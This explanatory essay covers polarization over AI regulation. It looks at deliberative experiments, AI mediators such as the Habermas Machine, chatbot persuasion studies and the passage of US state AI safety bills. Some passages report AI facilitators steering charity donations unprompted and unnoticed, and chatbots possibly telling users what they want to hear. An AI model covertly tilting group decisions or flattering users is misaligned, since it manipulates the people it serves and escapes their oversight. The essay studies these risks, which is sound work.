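In December 2024, vTaiwan sought views on a proposed basic law by asking what Taiwan should consider when regulating AI. Online, 104 people voted in Polis, which sorted them into five opinion groups. Three days after the vote closed, 44 people attended a workshop in Taipei. The organizers picked the five statements that had divided online voters most, whereas most consultations of this kind look for common ground. Participants rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), heard from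 people with different views and rated it again.

Yang and Bachmann's polarization index divides the standard deviation of the answers after the discussion by the standard deviation before it, so an index below 1 means that opinions moved closer together. The index was 0.75 for the statement that AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data, a drop of about 25% in the standard deviation. For leaving AI's impact on industry to the market, it was 0.95, a drop of only about 5%.

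Fewer participants changed their answer on the market statement (30.0%) than on disclosure (53.1%). Yang and Bachmann attribute this to entrenched positions. That explanation partly restates the result, since nobody asked participants how long or how firmly they had held their views. Entrenchment is still plausible, because how far to trust markets is an old political question that most adults have already answered, while few have thought about whether a company should publish its training data. A discussion is therefore more likely to give people their first arguments about disclosure than about markets.

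Participants' opinions converged most on the statement about disclosure, but they also became less favourable to this transparency rule, and its average rating fell from −0.03 to −0.34. The average rating for the statement that governments should prevent AI from reinforcing stereotypes rose from −0.17 to 0.69. A campaigner who organizes a discussion may therefore reduce division without building support for safety measures.

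All these figures come from a few dozen people who chose to attend, and the 53.1% is probably 17 people out of 32. The workshop had no control group, so some of the convergence may have come from asking the same questions twice. Yang and Bachmann also acknowledge that displaying votes live may have pulled people towards the prevailing opinion.

### Consultations on how AI systems should behave

AI companies have used open consultations too. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* describes a June 2023 exercise in which a representative sample of 1,000 Americans submitted and ranked statements about making AI safe for the public. OpenAI agreed to consider the results and respond to them, but did not commit to following them.

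Later that year, in a project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to ask roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the rules that won broad support. A text on SayIt, a Taiwanese archive of public meetings, describes assemblies that worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on similar collective constitutions.

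The Collective Intelligence Project runs Global Dialogues, international surveys in which participants also vote on one another's ideas. The ninth round, on AI's role in democracy, had 1,103 participants in 69 countries. About half (49.7%) wanted AI to help them understand community decisions that they would then make themselves, while 3.7% wanted it to decide for them. Only 13.5% would base new rules on common ground identified by AI.

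The project warns that its survey is not a representative poll. It recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants were mostly urban and comfortable online, and 67% were under 35. With an average of 16 people per country, the survey can't show whether countries disagree, let alone whether parties within them do.

### Whether division falls outside the room

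Members of the AI assemblies changed their minds, but the published figures do not show that they moved closer together. In Belgium, average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. The average rating of AI as a threat to employment also fell, from 2.9 to 1.5, although the members' report warns of rising unemployment. These averages do not measure the spread of opinion, and the panel had no control group. Swiss members also left with a more favourable view of AI. These results resemble those of the deliberative polls, in which people mostly moved towards accepting AI on conditions.

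No organizer of these assemblies appears to have measured opinion among people who did not take part. In Belgium, few of those people can have heard about the panel, because very few journalists came even though the organizers invited the press every weekend. The members said the lack of media interest surprised them.

More publicity might not have been enough. Petit and Oleart draw on the philosopher Cristina Lafont, who calls such panels a "shortcut" because they require the public to defer blindly to the few people who deliberated. The Global Dialogues give her some support, since only 8.4% of participants said they would most like another person to make community decisions for them. But the question did not mention lotteries or assemblies, and people might trust a panel of ordinary citizens more than they trust an official.

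Ireland's are the best-known citizens' assemblies on issues that went to a national vote. Members considered marriage equality and abortion before referendums on each, and voters approved both changes. The assemblies may have helped by showing politicians that a cautious public was ready to decide. But the votes don't show how much of the public's support came from the assemblies, or whether the two sides grew closer.

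An experiment could test how an assembly affects people who did not take part. Researchers would show one random group a proposal on AI, and show another the same proposal with an account of how citizens chosen by lottery had agreed on it. If the partisan gap were smaller in the second group, the assembly would have worked as a nonpartisan cue. The COVID-19 experiments give some reason for hope, since a public health agency's advice on masks did not divide people by party. But Americans already knew that agency, and they would first need an explanation of what an assembly is.

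## AI systems as mediators

AI mediators moderate discussions, summarize them or write statements that people who disagree can accept. A language model can read people's opinions and reasons and draft a compromise that none of them proposed. A citizens' assembly needs days of meetings and trained facilitators to produce a text that its members accept. Polis is much cheaper than an assembly, but it can only count votes on statements already written. The main experiments with AI mediators come from Britain, the United States, Germany and Finland, and few of them concern AI policy.

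### How the Habermas Machine works

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built the best-known AI mediator and called it the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, a German theorist who stressed the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. The members of a group never speak to one another. They send text to the machine and get text back, in a procedure that takes about 15 minutes per question. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe the steps in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*

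1. Each of up to five people writes a short paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts many statements that the group might accept, for example 32.
3. Another language model, the reward model, takes one person's opinion and one draft and predicts how much that person would agree with it. With five people and 32 drafts it makes 160 predictions, which give a predicted ranking of the drafts for each person.
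4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the machine shows the group the drafts that did best.
5. The participants rank these drafts themselves, and the winner becomes the group's statement.
6. Each participant writes a criticism of the statement. The machine drafts new versions from the opinions, the first statement and the criticisms, and repeats the predicted and real votes.
7. The participants choose between the original winner and the revised one.

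The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares drafts two at a time. Suppose five people are discussing who should test AI models before release, and the reward model predicts these rankings for three drafts.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Government tests | Independent auditors test | Companies test |
| Two | Companies test | Independent auditors test | Government tests |
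| One | Independent auditors test | Government tests | Companies test |

Only one person puts the auditors first, so a count of first choices would tie the government and the companies. But three of the five prefer auditors to the government, and a different three prefer auditors to the companies. The draft on auditors wins both comparisons, so the group sees it. Sometimes no draft beats all the others, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The Schulze method then compares chains of wins and judges each chain by its narrowest win.

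An earlier DeepMind system added up scores instead of combining rankings. That rewards exaggeration, because someone who claims to hate a draft can outweigh several people who mildly like it. Rankings limit this effect, because the worst anyone can do to a draft is put it last.

The researchers removed parts of the machine to see which ones mattered, and found that the simulated election contributed most to people's approval. The reward model was small and already dated, but it predicted preferences better than a large general-purpose model because the team had trained it on rankings by real participants. The machine therefore depends on who those participants were. They were 2,110 British users of an online research platform, with too few over 65.

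### Common ground and minority views

In experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), slightly more than 56% favoured the machine's statements, where 50% would have meant no preference. The human mediators were only playing the role, so the result is weak evidence about experienced negotiators. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on speed, since the machine needed seconds and the human mediators several minutes.

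Groups were less divided on the question afterwards. Opinions also converged on some topics in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members matched the British population demographically. Participants usually felt they had influenced the result, and almost none reported pressure to adopt a particular view.

People can approve a statement without changing their minds, though. Tessler and colleagues define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. Members of Belgium's citizens' panel on AI accepted messages in a similar way when they voted to include them in their report.

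The researchers also measured dissenters' influence by comparing each group's statement with its members' opinions, using text embeddings, which represent texts as points in space so that those with similar meanings lie close together. The first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, so one dissenter in a group of five had about a fifth of the influence. After the round of criticism, the minority had more influence than its numbers warranted, probably because people who dislike a statement have more to say about it. This helps protect a minority from being ignored, but it could also reward whoever complains most, which would favor people who argue about AI for a living.

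Some critics object to the goal of consensus itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarizes work by Volpe, who points out that Habermas, the philosopher the Habermas Machine is named after, did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández examines the idea of democracy built into the machine. On this view, choosing what the system optimizes, what data trains it and how it counts votes amounts to choosing what deliberation is for.

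Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground can include a precise account of a disagreement. For example, a group could agree that companies should report serious AI incidents, while recording that its members are split over pausing AI development. That would be more useful to a legislator than a vague sentence that everyone accepts. But the machine selects statements by predicted approval, and its designers concede that this could produce short, bland statements with large, diverse groups. They have tested it only on small groups.

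For larger groups, they propose working in layers. A thousand people would split into 100 tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The machine would then look for agreement within each cluster of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at every level. A minority view spread thinly across the tables might still be lost in the first layer.

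### Moderating live discussion

Participants in the Habermas Machine do not talk to each other directly. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), also at Google DeepMind, tested AI systems that join a live conversation. They put 879 people into groups of three and asked them to divide a real donation budget of $7,200 among charities. In each of three rounds, the members privately split a budget among three charities, discussed it by text for five minutes and then split it again. The more a group agreed, the more its choices counted towards the final donations.

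One experiment, with 204 people, compared facilitators built on models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The other, with 675, compared having no facilitator with having one that mainly summarized the discussion or one that watched for common failures such as drifting off topic or agreeing too early. Neither experiment found that a facilitator significantly improved agreement. Participants still preferred having one, most often because it made the discussion feel more inclusive, but neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed that people took part more equally.

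The AI facilitators shifted the share of money going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points without changing the overall level of agreement, although nobody had told them to favour a charity. Participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions, so asking them whether it had been fair would not have revealed the problem. The analysis of this steering was exploratory, the discussions lasted only five minutes, and newer models may behave differently.

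These results do not contradict those for the Habermas Machine, which chooses its text by vote and lets people criticize it. They suggest that the vote matters more than the presence of an articulate AI.

The software on Stanford's deliberative polling platform does much less, by design. It manages the agenda, times speakers, prompts quiet ones, and sometimes privately suggests an argument that the group has hardly discussed. It does not take part in the conversation as a character or summarize what people think. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) reports that more than 30,000 people used the platform between 2018 and 2025, and that 54 events had at least 100 participants.

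The October 2026 paper by Gelauff and colleagues describes the platform without testing it, but cites two randomized trials. In Finland, researchers assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, to meet by video with a human moderator, or to use the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. An audio-only trial in Nepal mostly confirmed this. Software can apparently manage turns without weakening the effect of deliberation, which removes much of the cost of running more of it. Gelauff and colleagues say they have not been able to reproduce the camaraderie of shared meals and coffee breaks, which may be a real loss if the aim is to reduce dislike between opposing groups.

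Two projects have used AI to support discussion of AI itself. In one, researchers at the University of Turku in Finland ran an experiment in spring 2026 with about 400 students on the use of AI in higher education. Some groups used AI to learn about the subject, some used it to combine different viewpoints, some did both and some did neither, according to *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?* by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues. This design can separate the effect of AI as a tutor from its effect as a mediator. The paper's abstract mentions results on knowledge, attitudes and trust but does not give them.

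In the other project, Washington, D.C.'s technology office worked with DELiberationIO, a platform from Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Users first consider a topic alone, then talk to an AI that questions their reasoning, then see how other users' opinions are distributed, and finally answer follow-up questions written by the AI. The city used the platform on July 15, 2025, at a public session on how government should use AI. According to *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (The Stanford Daily, 2025), the office concluded that residents wanted AI to help them deal with the government.

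That conclusion is hard to interpret. Residents who came to an AI session and were willing to use an AI platform may have liked AI more than others did. One of the developers said people responded very positively to petitions written with an AI moderator's help, but the newspaper gives no measurements. More controlled research has since tested the idea of holding the AI conversation before the group discussion. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) compares people who talk to an AI "reflector" before joining a three-person discussion with people who reflect unaided or watch an irrelevant video.

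### Summarizing opinions and speaking for people

Governments are more likely to use AI to summarize public comments than to mediate between citizens, because they already receive more comments than their staff can read. Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Weinberg (2026) sees great promise in this use of AI but warns that summaries tend to make people sound more united than they are.

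In Weinberg's example, 10,000 people comment on a transit plan and 200 of them worry about one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary may file those 200 comments under "community impact", and its readers would not know that the neighbourhood had been mentioned. The same could happen to comments on an AI bill. If most people wrote about jobs and deepfakes and a few hundred wrote about losing control of advanced systems, a heading such as "safety concerns" would hide a disagreement over what the bill should do. Weinberg proposes showing participants how the summarizing software classified their comments so that they can correct it, and rejecting any tool that loses more dissenting views than a human summarizer would.

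*Habermolt* (2026) goes further and has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. The argument for this is that an AI mediator can handle thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion moves on. Representatives would remove that burden, but there would be little reason to expect less polarization, because an agreement between two people's representatives doesn't bring the people themselves closer together unless they read it and are persuaded.

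### Conversations with a chatbot

Far more people talk to chatbots alone than will ever join a mediated group. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested how these conversations affect political opinions. It used deliberative polls, in which people read a balanced briefing and discuss the issue with opponents, as a standard for judging whether a chatbot's influence is good or bad without requiring agreement on the right opinions. If talking to a chatbot moves people's opinions in the same direction as a deliberative poll does, that counts in the chatbot's favour.

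A preregistered experiment used 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls, including America in One Room and the 2023 Meta forum on chatbots. Each of the 4,088 American participants gave their opinions on one of 12 topics, talked with one of six chatbots and gave their opinions again. The chatbots ran on 2025 models from OpenAI (GPT-5), Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4), Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash), Meta (Llama 4 Scout), xAI (Grok 4) and the Chinese company DeepSeek (V3.1). A quarter of participants talked about travel instead, as a control group.

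About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Across the proposals, average opinion tended to move the way it had moved in the polls, and this relationship was statistically significant for the questions about politics and for those about chatbots. No such relationship appeared among people who had talked about travel. But the chatbots did not make people less divided, as the table shows. Both rows use a scale from 0 to 10.

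| Change in | Deliberative polls | Chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinion (standard deviation) | −0.13 | +0.10 to +0.11 |
| Distance between the average Democrat and the average Republican | −0.31 | +0.03 (not significant) |

The spread of opinion did not rise significantly more than in the control group, so the chatbots may not have caused all of the increase. The more important result is that the gap between the parties did not narrow. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that chatbots are more likely than human opponents to tell people what they want to hear. Another difference is that every participant in a deliberative poll meets the same experts and several people who disagree, while a chatbot conversation covers only one person's concerns.

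Average opinion can shift in the right direction while the public remains just as divided. That might satisfy a government that wanted Americans to understand AI policy better, but a government that wanted the parties to agree would still need to bring their supporters together, in person or by video.

### Chatbots that play a partisan

A chatbot can also play a political opponent. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) used this in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* to find out which conversations make people feel warmer towards the other party. In real life, someone from the other party usually disagrees, so researchers can't easily tell whether people are reacting to the party or to the disagreement. Researchers can separate the two by having a chatbot play, for example, a Republican who supports a Democrat's position.

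In September 2025, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue and described their position. They then had a short conversation with a chatbot that presented itself as a member of their own party or the opposing one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them. The table compares the other three combinations with a chatbot from their own party that agreed. Warmth is the gap between feeling thermometer ratings of one's own party and the opposing party. The other two measures use a scale from 1 to 5.

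| Chatbot's role | Gap in warmth | Satisfaction with the conversation | Willingness to discuss politics like this again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 | −0.28 | −0.63 |
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 | −0.80 | −0.23 |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.0 | −0.71 | −0.82 |

The agreeing opponent did the most to narrow the gap between how much people liked their own party and the other one, mainly by making them like the other party more. The disagreeing ally narrowed it by making people like their own party less, which is a less appealing way to reduce polarization. The effect of the disagreeing opponent disappeared when the researchers looked only at people who had correctly understood the chatbot's position. People's own positions did not become more or less extreme in any of the conversations.

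When 1,627 of the participants answered the questions again at least four weeks later, the effects on warmth had disappeared. The five-degree change was more than three times what Stray and colleagues got from altering social media feeds, but they altered the feeds for months, while this study used one conversation. Kim and colleagues regard their immediate results as an upper limit on any lasting change, partly because people may have answered as they thought the researchers wanted. The study also had no comparison group that skipped the conversation, so if chatting with an agreeable member of their own party makes people more partisan, some of the difference comes from that.

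People liked the useful conversations less than the flattering one, so a company that wanted satisfied users would have little reason to offer the useful ones. The effect might also be weaker on AI policy, because an opponent's agreement is surprising when the parties have taken opposite sides, and they have not done so on AI. A chatbot playing an AI enthusiast who wants mandatory safety testing might surprise more people than one playing a Republican who wants it.

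### The AI penalty

The experiments above involve people who agreed to take part, often through websites that pay them. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked what the German public thinks of using AI in deliberation. In February 2025 they showed 1,850 people descriptions of tasks in running a deliberation, such as summarizing arguments, checking facts or dealing with disruptive participants. Each person saw six of 12 tasks and read that an AI would do three of them, chosen at random, and humans would do the other three.

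People were less interested in taking part in a deliberation when AI did a task in it, and they expected the discussion to be of lower quality. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this the AI penalty. It is small on average, about 0.15 standard deviations for interest and 0.22 for expected quality. People were especially reluctant to let AI summarize content, structure arguments and combine opinions, which is close to what the Habermas Machine does. They objected less to AI checking facts, although it is more likely to make mistakes at that task.

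The penalty for using AI in deliberation varied widely with people's concern about AI's risks to the economy, international security, government, election campaigns and human existence. The researchers' estimates imply that AI lowered interest in taking part by about 0.47 points for someone whose concern was one standard deviation above average, and by about 0.13 points for someone one standard deviation below. People who expected great benefits from AI viewed deliberation with and without it much the same way, or even preferred the kind with AI.

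None of these people had tried an AI mediator, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch accept that trying one might win some of them over. That would explain why participants in the DeepMind experiments liked the AI mediator's work. But people decide whether to join before they have tried one, so the penalty still lowers participation.

People can also lose trust in a mediator when someone attacks it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) report an experiment they ran with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control is beneficial. ChatGPT tried to change their minds in a three-round conversation. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing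 party.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. The share who abandoned the belief completely was 34.4% without a warning and 22.1% with the strongest one. That warning included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with Donald Trump for Democrats and with Nancy Pelosi for Republicans. It raised suspicion in both parties, so the same company could seem hostile to either side depending on which plausible detail people saw.

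The warning made the chatbot less persuasive, but most of its effect remained. People who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more. This may be partly a good thing for a mediator, since the Habermas Machine depends on participants who criticize its drafts. The warnings also made people less willing to use AI in this way again and less supportive of politicians who use it to learn about policy.

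### When the dispute is about AI

Distrust of AI keeps some people out of AI-run discussions about taxes or immigration, but when the topic is AI safety measures, it also skews the range of views. The people most worried about AI's risks are the most reluctant to join, so participants will tend to be less worried than the public. If 80% of them approve a statement, it will look like broad consensus even though many people who would have objected didn't take part. Organizers could correct for this only by measuring attitudes to AI when recruiting and balancing the groups accordingly, as the Swiss assembly did for left and right. Even that won't work if the most worried people all refuse to join.

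The developer's interest in the outcome is a separate problem, because Google and the other companies whose models could mediate would be subject to the licences, tests and pauses that a group might discuss. They could influence the result without deceiving anyone. For example, a proposal for a pause cannot win if none of the 32 drafts contains it. The reward model may also mispredict the preferences of people whose views were rare in its training data or who write in non-standard English, and its mistakes would then count as their votes. The experiment on charities shows that a facilitator can tilt decisions without being told to and without participants noticing. Weinberg's general complaint that a few AI laboratories and technology firms control the tools of deliberation is strongest when the subject is whether to restrain those firms.

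Defenders of AI mediation answer that participants keep the final say, since they rank the drafts, criticize the winner and can reject the revision. Tessler and colleagues describe the machine's output as a proposal for people to approve or refuse. They have published the questions and data from their experiments. They also checked whether biases in the machine's statements had swayed participants' beliefs and found no relationship. For future systems, they suggest showing people how the machine expects them to vote, so that they can correct it. These are good answers to the charge of hidden manipulation, but weaker against a poor choice of drafts, since a participant who has never heard of an option will not notice that it is missing.

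Human mediators also have opinions, and participants thought the machine's statements were less biased than those people wrote. But a biased model would affect every group that uses it, while a biased human mediator affects only one. The two sides in a dispute can also question and reject a human mediator, as is normal in labour and diplomatic negotiations.

Comparing rival models could expose a slant in one of them. In *DeliberationBench*, six models from six competing companies had almost the same influence on people's opinions, which counts against the fear that each company's chatbot pushes its own line. This is reassuring on most subjects but less so on AI, because all six companies make AI and a slant they shared would not show up as a difference between their models. Hewitt and colleagues recommend paying special attention to cases where a model moves opinion away from the deliberative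 polls in a way that benefits its maker. However, their polls on chatbots come from a forum commissioned by Meta, which makes one of the six models.

Public ownership would address the conflict of interest more directly. Weinberg wants governments and foundations to pay for open-source platforms, independent standards and officials who can audit the software. A university could also build its own version of the Habermas Machine on a model with public weights. To match the original's accuracy, the university would have to train a reward model on the preferences of thousands of people, because general-purpose models predicted those preferences less well. Some critics would still object that the underlying model came from an AI company.

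Even a mediator that everyone trusted would need honest participants. The Habermas Machine depends on people reporting their opinions sincerely, and Tessler and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether they would when real political decisions depended on the result. Someone who wants a moderate outcome might claim to hold an extreme view to pull the compromise in their direction. Few members of the public would know how to do this well, but the argument about AI attracts engineers, lobbyists and campaigners who understand how such a system works.

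## How division affects the passage of safety measures

A proposal that most supporters of both parties accept can still fail to become law. Legislators have to believe that voters care about it, and whoever controls the agenda has to bring it to a vote. It then needs enough votes and the signature of a president or governor. Companies and donors can intervene at every step, and so can supporters of regulation who prefer a different bill. In the main American fights over AI safety measures, these obstacles have mattered more than the divide between the parties.

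### From opinion to law

Estimates of how much voters care about AI differ. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan told a Newsweek webinar after the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. Yet CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which over half of voters called data centres a major factor. Both findings can be true, because a voter can call five issues major and still vote on the economy. Data centres also affect people's electricity bills, which AI model testing does not.

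When few people base their vote on an issue, the politicians who set the agenda have more freedom. In Congress, party leaders and committee chairs can keep a popular bill from reaching the floor. They can also attach an unpopular provision to a budget or defence bill that members feel obliged to pass.

Most bills also need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. If a majority party has 53 senators, all in favour of mandatory testing, it needs seven of the other 47, about 15%. The bill could pass despite a good deal of disagreement between the parties, and would fail only if at least 41 of the 47 did not vote to end debate. A president's veto raises the requirement to two-thirds of each chamber.

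The vote thresholds for passing a bill in Congress make existing law hard to change. Division in Congress makes it harder to pass a federal testing law, but also harder to override state AI laws. The effect of polarization on safety measures therefore depends on whether their supporters or their opponents need to pass a bill.

| Measure | Floor votes | What is known about party | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
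| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Senate 32–1, Assembly 48–15 | At least 14 Assembly Democrats did not vote for it | Vetoed by a Democrat |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Senate 37–0 (early text), Assembly 59–7, Senate 29–8 (final text) | 27 Democrats and 10 Republicans backed the early text | Signed |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Senate 58–1, Assembly 119–22 | At least 17 Republican senators and 16 Republican Assembly members backed it | Signed after the governor won changes |
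| Removal of a ban on state AI laws, U.S. Senate, 2025 | 99–1 | 52 Republicans and all 47 in the Democratic caucus voted to remove it | Ban removed |

The "at least" figures compare the vote totals with the number of seats each party held.

### SB 1047: a veto from the bill's own party

SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, would have applied to companies that spent $100 million training an AI model or $10 million modifying one. According to CalMatters (2024), they would have had to test whether the model could enable critical harm, such as attacks on infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

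Democrats held 62 of the Assembly's 80 seats, so at least 14 of them voted against the bill or did not vote. Not voting has the same effect as voting no, because a bill needs 41 votes to pass the Assembly regardless of how many members vote. An override would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received, and California's legislature had not overridden a governor's veto in more than forty years.

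Public opinion was not the obstacle to SB1047. Critics had complained that earlier polls on the bill were slanted, so the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for regulation, wrote a new one with Dean Ball, a Mercatus Center researcher who is sceptical of regulating AI. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* prints the main question in full. The question describes the bill's audits, its new state board and the attorney general's power to sue, then gives the opponents' argument that the bill would concentrate power in a few companies and harm open-source AI, and the supporters' argument that future models could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons.

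In a poll of 1,018 likely California voters, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Support was 68% among Democrats and 53% among Republicans. The sample probably included only a few hundred Republicans, so the narrow majority among them is uncertain, but the overall majority is clear. The poll's joint authorship makes it one of the most trustworthy on any AI bill.

A later question in the same poll named supporters of the bill, including Elon Musk, who was by then backing Donald Trump, and critics, including the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Only 48% sided with the supporters and 33% with the critics. The partisan gap fell from 15 points to three, mostly because Democratic support fell by 18 points. The question also asked people to choose between two camps instead of judging a bill, so the names may not explain all of the drop. Still, these cross-party cues seem to have narrowed the gap by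 reducing support for a popular bill.

Industry opposition best explains the veto, and it worked through a split among Democrats. Most of the leading AI companies are in California, so Democrats from the San Francisco area had a regional reason to listen to them. Advocates of regulation were also divided. Academic and civil society groups were among the bill's critics, and one argument against it was that AI law should deal with current harms first, which is a long-standing dispute between the safety and ethics camps.

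### SB 53: agreement on a narrower bill

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts on advanced AI models. Its leaders included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047. Wiener then based a new bill, SB 53, on the group's recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor".

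SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It does not require developers to test models to a standard set by the state. The versions in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that an earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement. The final law also stops California's cities and counties from making their own new rules on catastrophic risk from advanced AI, a limited form of preemption.

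The bill's best-known vote, 37–0 in the Senate in May 2025, is misleading because the bill did not yet include the duties to publish and report. All ten Republican senators voted in favour, including their leader, Brian Jones (California Legislature, 2025). At that point the bill mainly protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The duties to publish and report came from the experts' report, published on June 17, three weeks after the vote.

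The Senate passed the final text 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). At least five of the eight opponents had voted for the earlier version in May, because only three senators did not vote then. The opponents were probably among the Senate's ten Republicans. If so, the party divide appeared only once the bill put duties on companies, and it did not change the result because Democrats had enough votes to pass the bill.

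Newsom signed the law exactly a year after his veto. Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill* reports that at least part of the industry had accepted this bill. Anthropic endorsed it. Voters had no obvious reason to be more favourable in 2025 than in 2024, but the new bill required much less of companies, so fewer of them fought it.

### The RAISE Act: pressure after the vote

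New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed a similar course, except that it was weakened after the legislature had voted. Both chambers passed it by large bipartisan majorities in June 2025. In October the governor, Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, had still not signed it. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, suggested that matching laws in New York and California would be better protected against a federal override.

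Hochul signed in December, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought the act closer to SB 53 and cut its maximum fines from tens of millions of dollars to $3 million. The parties had not disagreed enough to affect the result. The companies had lost in the legislature, where they needed dozens of votes, but they needed only the governor's agreement to get much of what they wanted. In New York, as in California, industry pressure on a Democratic governor explains the outcome better than party does.

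Its main sponsor in the Assembly, Alex Bores, then ran for Congress, and the fight over the act became a fight over his candidacy.

### Preemption: a fight that divided Republicans

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's budget bill by a single vote. It included a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws on AI. Republican leaders had put the ban in that bill because the Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority.

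A week later the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and the polling firm Echelon Insights published a survey of 1,022 voters. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 59% opposed the ban, with Republicans opposing it by 50% to 31%. Common Sense Media was leading a coalition against the ban, and some of the survey's questions invited agreement. One, which 78% of Republicans agreed with, referred to forcing states "to sit on the sidelines for a full decade" "in such fast-moving times". The 50–31 result deserves more weight because it comes from a plainer question.

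On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to one to remove the ban. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. Republicans had been divided over the ban before the vote. Ted Cruz of Texas had championed it, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had negotiated a milder five-year version with him before abandoning it. Blackburn feared the ban would weaken a Tennessee law that protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Seventeen Republican governors had also objected. Once the compromise collapsed, there was little to gain from defending the ban, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

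Republican leaders tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill and failed. In December, Trump issued his order against state AI laws. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so Trump also told his advisers to draft a national framework for Congress to pass.

The most detailed polling on these attempts comes from the Institute for Family Studies (IFS), a conservative group that campaigns against preemption. It found opposition of about three to one in June and again in November 2025. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), also from IFS, tested whether the issue could cost a candidate votes. The survey had almost 6,200 respondents, with extra samples from five Republican states and Michigan. Each person read about one congressional candidate, whose party and position on AI were assigned at random, and said whether that position made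 them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

Supporting company liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Supporting limits on state AI laws hurt Republican candidates badly in the 17 states where Trump had done best, including among Republican-leaning voters. In the most Democratic states, however, Republican-leaning voters liked Republican candidates who supported those limits.

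Toscano and Stone concede that people are poor judges of what would change their vote. Their most striking result also relies on groups of only about 170 people, because three positions, two candidate parties, three kinds of state and two kinds of voter make 36 combinations. But the result fits the behaviour of the governors and Blackburn, whose voters live in the states where the penalty was largest.

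Regional differences and a split inside the Republican party explain the defeat of federal preemption of state AI laws in 2025. The party's leaders and its allies in the technology industry wanted preemption, but its governors and social conservatives did not. Supporters of regulation, who are usually divided, united against it because groups concerned with children, artists, civil rights and catastrophic risk all had state laws to protect.

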